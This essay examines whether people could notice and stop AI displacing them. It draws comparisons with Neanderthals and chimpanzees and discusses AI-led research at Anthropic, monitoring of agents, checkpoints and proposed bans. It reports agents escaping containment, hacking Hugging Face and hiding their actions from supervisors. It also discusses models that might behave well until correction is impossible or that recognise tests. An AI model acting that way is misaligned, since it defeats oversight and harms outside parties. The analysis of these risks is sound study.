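In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Soni (2026) reports in the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work.

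A rise from 1% to 26% is a 35-fold increase in the odds. The February share was below 1%, so the true increase was at least that large, and it took six months. In the Neanderthal example, with a 5% advantage per generation, a 35-fold increase would take nearly 1,800 years.

The growth rate is much less certain than the 26%. If the February share was 0.1%, the odds grew about 350-fold by the time the share reached 26%. Reuters dates the starting figure of 1% to March rather than February, which would make the rise a month shorter. Anthropic also used ratings from its own models for the estimate, so a change in how those models judge research could look like a change in who leads it.

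If the odds kept growing 35-fold every six months, Claude would lead 99% of the work by about June 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a slightly slower extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Such forecasts assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads. That may be wrong, since people tend to delegate the easiest tasks first.

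The 26% also measures something different from the newcomers' share in the Neanderthal example. The Neanderthals lost each valley the newcomers took, but Anthropic's staff do not lose a project when Claude leads it. According to Soni, Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured. People supervised it and could stop it.

Delegating a larger share of research to AI models can make supervision harder, but the percentage alone doesn't determine who is in control. People could delegate 90% of their research and keep control if they could understand the results and stop the work. They could lose control after delegating 5% if that included the security of the computers the models run on.

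### Signs that separate delegation from displacement

To tell useful delegation from the early stages of displacement, people need to know who can reverse decisions, who controls resources, and whether humans can check the work.

The ability to reverse decisions is the easiest of these to test, because people can try reversing one. A company could overrule a model's choice of experiment, or run a project for a week without AI. If the work slows down but continues, the company has only delegated it. If nobody remembers how to do the work, or the company can't tolerate a week's delay, people have already given up some control, even though no AI took it from them. Regular trials would reveal this loss before an emergency did.

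Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress with that of a new employee, who first carries out tasks that others specify, then designs the approach to a goal, and finally decides which problems are worth working on. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Most of that could be work at the earlier stages. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the direction of research as an example of the more consequential decisions that AI makes when it leads instead of collaborating.

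Some evidence suggests that Claude is getting better at such choices. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step in a session is a smaller decision than choosing what the company should study, but the first can gradually lead to the second.

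With AI, the resources to watch are money, electricity and, above all, computing power. Soni reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the figure was 12%. These figures show priorities but not who set them. A clear danger sign would be an AI system using processors or money that no person had approved. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify, so outsiders might detect unapproved use of it even if the developer missed it.

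AI agents already do so much work that checking it is difficult. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Spending ten seconds checking each decision would take more than 17,000 full-time staff. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out, but at this volume software must do most of the screening.

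The screening blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. This rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything unacceptable, or that the screening misses a lot. If it catches 99% of unacceptable actions, about 200 got through, compared with about 21,000 if it catches half. To find out, the company would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the screening stops.

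The ability to check matters most among the signs because the others depend on it. Someone with the authority to reverse a decision won't do so unless they can tell that the decision was bad. Likewise, a manager who approves a budget based on reports that only an AI can evaluate can't tell whether the budget should be rejected.

### The case that danger will show early

AI systems act so often that even rare faults should turn up. If an agent did something dangerous once in every million decisions, a billion decisions a month would produce about a thousand examples each month. By contrast, a Neanderthal might have met modern humans a few times in a lifetime.

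Weaker systems also come before stronger ones, so if a tendency to deceive people or seek power develops gradually, developers should see clumsy versions of it in models that cannot yet hide it well or do much damage. Some examples of unwanted behaviour are already public. Soni reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and said it would begin to publish such reports regularly.

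Developers can also decide in advance what would count as a warning. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets if its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Shortly before its shares went on sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

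Outsiders have been able to check such claims to some extent. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

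In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. If both judgements are right, the warning came before the danger, which is encouraging.

Observers disagree about whether AI's part in research is a warning. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, describes some who expected a rapid acceleration that would make AI harder to understand and control, and others who saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. The evidence from 2026 counts against the second view on speed, because ordinary programming tools had not doubled the pace of progress, but it doesn't settle whether people will lose control.

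### The case that capability can outrun visible harm

Capability can grow for a long time without visible harm, because some kinds of harm become possible only above a certain level. Suppose an AI would need ten times its present capability to take control of something important and keep it. The Next Web reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If the capability needed to take control grew at the same rate, the AI would reach that level in about 13 months, instead of 23 at the earlier pace. Two months before then, it would have about 70% of the capability it needed and would still have done no visible harm.

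Task length is a poor measure of the ability to take control, so the dates in this example mean little. But the example shows why a record without disasters can be misleading, since Neanderthals also had one 60,000 years ago, before they died out.

Measurements of the most capable models are also getting worse. The title of a November 2026 update by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at that time managed tasks of about five hours. By early March a new model managed tasks of about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was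 much too conservative.

The estimate of 12 hours had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. At one doubling every four months, those limits are more than 14 months of progress apart. With that much uncertainty, people can't use the measurement to determine whether they are a year away from a threshold or have already crossed it.

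Pretraining loss, another measure developers use to track progress, has a different gap. It shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore make a model much better at research without changing its pretraining loss.

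A change in the pace of AI progress can also take a long time to show up in the data. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, found that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The data include a model from November 2025, so the analysis came at least 19 months after the change. Researchers may have suspected the change sooner, but they needed many later scores to be confident in it.

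The people best placed to see the danger are mostly inside the AI companies. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could believe that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of models the company had not released are included. Outsiders are rather like Neanderthals in Europe, who could not see how large the population in Africa was. The difference is that some people can assess the unreleased models and could choose to share the results.

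Anthropic has so far made public only part of its evidence on how much AI speeds up its research. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic considered it plausible in a confidential version that the speed-up was already greater than that. The difference matters because twofold is the company's own threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a real concern, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusion.

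Outside reviews can also come late. METR published its review of the mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Its May review of a February risk report was harsher. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Readers who relied on the February report alone would have had no independent check on it for months.

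A danger is hardest to see when an AI has reason to hide it. The arguments from rare faults and from weaker models both assume that a model behaves dangerously whenever it is inclined to. But a model that expected humans to correct it might behave well until they no longer could. The promise-keeping experiment by Højmark and colleagues has already shown how much a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes its graders reward.

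Developers can look for this by testing models in situations that appear to be unobserved, or by examining their internal workings instead of relying on their behaviour. Such tests work only while the model cannot recognise them. If models improve at recognising tests faster than researchers improve at designing them, reported incidents could fall while the danger grows.

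## Could the threatened group still intervene?

Noticing a danger does not stop it. To prevent its own displacement, a group has to do four things:

1. recognise what is happening
2. agree to act
3. have the means to stop it
4. be able to bear the cost of stopping it

Chimpanzees could do very little to stop humans from displacing them. Some recognise snares, but no chimpanzee could connect a snare with the market for meat, and communities cannot make plans with each other. A party of chimpanzees could probably have killed a few early humans 300,000 years ago, but humans gave them no reason to at the time. By the time people were clearing the forest, attacking them was hopeless, and a community that lost adults in an attack would have needed decades to replace them, because a female usually gives birth only once every five or six years.

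Neanderthals were much better placed to intervene. They killed large animals with spears and could have driven off a small band of newcomers, and perhaps some did. But they had no way to agree to do this across a continent, and some may not have wanted to, since Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. Fighting was also dangerous for a band of 50 with perhaps a dozen hunters, because losing several of them would have threatened the whole band's survival.

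| | Chimpanzees | Neanderthals | Humans facing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Of single threats, such as snares | Perhaps of local losses | Widespread, but experts disagree about how serious the danger is |
| Agreement | Only within a community | Probably only between neighbouring bands | Possible, but very limited so far |
| Means | None against people with guns | Enough against small groups | Strong while people control chips and power |
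| Cost | Too high | Too high for a small band | Bearable now, but rising |

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the time after which the threatened group can no longer change the outcome. The group may not notice it, because nothing visible has to happen at that moment. In Kolodny and Feldman's simulation with migration only out of Africa, the Neanderthals lost every time. If the real Neanderthals could do nothing about migration, they had passed the point of no return before the first migrant arrived.

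Losing control and going extinct have separate points of no return. Mountain gorillas lost control of their future long ago, but rangers and vets could still save them from extinction. Humans could likewise lose the ability to govern themselves long before their survival was in doubt.

Agreeing and acting take time, so the point of no return can come before anyone recognises the danger. Suppose that doing without AI would cost a country 2% of its income today, that this cost doubles every year, and that voters would accept 16% at most. The country then has three years in which it could still give up AI. If it needs two years to agree on a plan and train people to take over the work, it has to start within the first year, while the cost is still below 4%. If it waits until the cost reaches 8%, it will be ready a year too late.

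International action often takes longer than that. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out those gases, and it took effect in 1989. They succeeded partly because industry could make affordable substitutes and because the ozone layer could still recover after a 15-year delay.

### Who controls the off switch?

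In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never flicked humanity's off switch, though they certainly had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary and "can anticipate threats and plan around them". A superintelligent agent could do the same, and would be much better at it.

But AI has an off switch of a kind that humanity never had. It runs on chips in buildings that people own, guard and connect to the grid, whereas humans did not depend on chimpanzees or Neanderthals for anything comparable.

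Unlike chimpanzees, which could not delay the arrival of rifles, humans can also use the law to restrict a technology that threatens them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the US government intervened twice in five weeks that summer to restrict or delay access to the most advanced AI models.

Bostrom's point still applies to the decision to use the switch. Someone with access has to want to turn the AI off and do so in time. Most people have no access, since a few companies and governments control the large data centres. An AI that understood its situation might also behave well for as long as people could turn it off, so they would see no reason to. Control of the hardware gives humans a much better means of intervening than any displaced species had, but it does not help them recognise the danger or agree to act.

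### Chances to intervene along the way

Richards and colleagues argued that people would have many chances to act, which they called checkpoints, before any struggle over an off switch. These included each major step towards a fully automated economy and the construction of data centres, since these "do not build themselves". They also argued that if governments started building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, people should do everything they could to stop them, however intelligent the AI was.

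Richards and colleagues also saw the checkpoints as a reason not to make preventing extinction by AI a global priority yet, because they expected people to know in advance when the risk was becoming credible.

In January 2025, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put this reasoning into premises, along with similar remarks by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Slightly reworded, the argument is:

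1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include decisions about whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, humans have an opportunity to intervene.

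Therefore, humans can prevent the threat by making the right decisions at these opportunities.

Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in checkpoints that come after someone builds a superintelligence. By definition, it would greatly exceed humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and persuasion, so it could probably get resources without anyone's permission. Power grids and banks might also depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would disrupt society. This argument is persuasive for superintelligence as they define it, but an AI could be dangerous well short of that level, and people might still be able to stop such an AI at a late checkpoint.

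They see more promise in intervening before a superintelligence is built, but this helps only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to forbid it. Developers have been surprised by what their models could do, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can give plausible but wrong explanations. Cooperation also has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, but no leading company joined.

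The premise that every checkpoint gives humans an opportunity is also ambiguous. A country may have the legal power to close a data centre but lack majority support for closing it, or have that support but be unable to run its hospitals afterwards. An opportunity is useful only if people meet all four requirements when it comes.

Several checkpoints offer less protection if the same pressure can defeat them all. Suppose people have a 50% chance of stopping at each of five checkpoints. If the outcomes are independent, people will fail to stop at any of the five about 3% of the time. If one cause, such as rivalry between two countries, decides the outcome at every checkpoint, they will fail to stop half the time.

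### When stopping becomes too expensive

Some chances to intervene may not be recognisable as decisions. Companies will automate one task at a time, each time for a sensible reason, and no parliament will vote on whether to have a fully automated economy.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover or any AI plotting against them. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people make choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes and lost revenue. If AI does the work and guards the borders, and taxes on its output fund the state, the government can ignore citizens with less risk.

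These losses can reinforce one another. People who earn less have less influence as customers, and companies that no longer need them can spend money on changing the law. If AI also produces most news and entertainment, it may influence what people want from politics.

Anyone with access to a data centre can always physically turn it off, but fewer and fewer people can cope with the consequences. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is a much smaller example of such a disruption. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The problem lasted days, and staff still knew how to do the work by hand. If AI had done that work for 20 years, many of those staff would have retired without training anyone to replace them.

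Competition makes it especially hard to be the first to rely less on AI. A company that returns work to people while its rivals keep using AI may lose customers, so it might automate more even if it would prefer that all companies automate less. Countries that fear falling behind militarily face the same problem.

One objection is that all this would be reversible if people still owned the companies and every AI system obeyed its owner, because they could use AI to understand what was happening and organise a response. This would help, but owners may not want what everyone else needs, and people who own nothing would have no system to instruct. The argument is also about trends, so it doesn't predict when the consequences of stopping would become unbearable. A government could delay that point by keeping trained staff in essential services and testing whether they can work without AI, though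 it would have to pay for this in years when nothing had gone wrong.

### What companies and governments have agreed

Many people at the AI companies now recognise the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The companies carry on anyway because their leaders increasingly think they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes them as urging governments and rivals to impose restraint.

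Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar about other countries. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes both men to argue for a bill that would halt new data centres.

Even sincere offers of this kind can leave everyone racing. Suppose that a company values the outcomes as follows:

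| | Every rival slows | Any rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows | 10 | 0 |
| The company races | 8 | 4 |

Slowing down is worth 10 to the company if every rival also slows and 0 otherwise. Racing is worth 8 if every rival slows and 4 otherwise. Slowing is therefore better on average only if the probability that every rival slows is above two-thirds. If each rival is 90% likely to slow, independently of the others, that probability is about 73% with three rivals, so the company slows. With four rivals it is about 66%, just below the threshold, so the company races. Inspections could change the decision by making each company more confident that the others will slow, even if no company's preferences changed. But if racing while every rival slows were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would race even if it knew the others would slow, and only penalties or a better deal could stop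 it.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, gives verification a central role. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly. Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, wants companies to reveal everything except the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that outsiders can check their work.

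The plan directly addresses how people could agree to intervene and have the means to do so, and a gradual slowdown would cost less than an abrupt stop. Its weakness is political. One commenter on the announcement objects that the plan assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028, and wonders why a government that had done so would leave AI companies in private hands. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster progress and dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy even though people would probably not listen.

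US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

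Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would give the government strong powers, including supervising the destruction of a superintelligence. But a regulator would have to decide which systems match humans across a broad range of tasks, and developers would dispute the answer. The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

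An American ban would also leave China free to continue. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

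That agreement covers one of the checkpoints, access to weapons, but not whether to build a superintelligence, where the two countries are still competing. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead, and the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Countries can also break agreements they have signed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to find. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

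*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty with commentary, accepts that the wider agreement it proposes would mean giving up America's technological lead, risking leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and hurting industry and financial markets. It argues that racing to build superintelligence would be worse. Voters would have to accept these losses before any disaster had happened, which is much harder than accepting them after one.

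### Giving up control on purpose

Unlike gorillas, who had no say in whether humans ran their forests, people may get to decide whether AI should run parts of their society, and some might say yes.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once statistics show that a car drives more safely than a person. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said people should keep their agency over the future.

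Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

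Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task. A city that lets AI drive its buses can still elect a new council and hire drivers. The distinction is less clear when AI does thousands of tasks that make up most of a government's work, because elected officials may then have little left to decide and nobody to carry out a different decision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could then still have the legal right to intervene but not know when to use it.

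The self-driving car argument also assumes that people can reverse their decision. They can compare accident rates and take a bad car off the road. They have no similar track record for an AI that governs, and they might never get to try another one.

### Would an accident or mass unemployment lead to a ban?

AI accidents might persuade governments to stop even if warnings have not. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that such accidents could serve as warning shots and unite the world behind a lasting ban on dangerous research. They conclude that, because preventing small accidents may make people complacent, it might be better to let some happen and use them to argue for a ban.

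Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that relying on an accident to prompt a ban is right or likely to work. It would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come. Companies could describe a small accident as a fault they had fixed, and a very large one might come too late for anyone to act. There may also be no accident before the dangerous system arrives, if weaker versions behave well until they are strong enough not to.

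A recent incident came close to the kind of accident Cappelen and colleagues had in mind. During a safety exercise in 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). So the accident helped produce a proposed ban, but the bill has little chance of passing.

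The history of nuclear power suggests that even a disaster may not be enough to make every country give up a technology. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power and Italy closed its reactors. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut its last reactors in 2023. But France kept most of its reactors, and China built many more. A country that closes its reactors is safer from accidents at home whatever others do, while banning superintelligence protects it much less if another country builds it.

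Sterri and Skjelbred think unemployment would be a better basis for a ban. If AI destroyed jobs quickly, it would be hard to dismiss the losses as a technical fault. Labour unions already organise across borders, and small businesses and employers' organisations might join them. But the change would have to be fast. If jobs disappeared slowly, some workers would find new ones, others would blame themselves for not learning new skills, and governments could calm the rest with small concessions.

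This reasoning leads the two philosophers to a conclusion much like the one they criticise. In the short run, it may favour faster automation and count against policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income. They consider speeding up automation ethically dubious, but less so than letting accidents happen, because people generally accept that companies may replace workers with machines. They also admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise international tensions and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, any of which would make a global agreement harder to reach. Campaigners who had helped to speed up automation would also struggle to win the trust of the workers it hurt.

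It is also unclear whether the shock will come. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah warned of "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale, while Altman thought a jobs apocalypse unlikely (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026)).

A backlash over jobs might come too late, because businesses adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that widespread automation should come before AI threatens human survival, because developers need enormous investments and investors will want profitable products along the way. But a product can be profitable without putting many people out of work, and companies already use unreleased models in their own research. AI could therefore become dangerous while most of the workers who might have stopped it still had their jobs.
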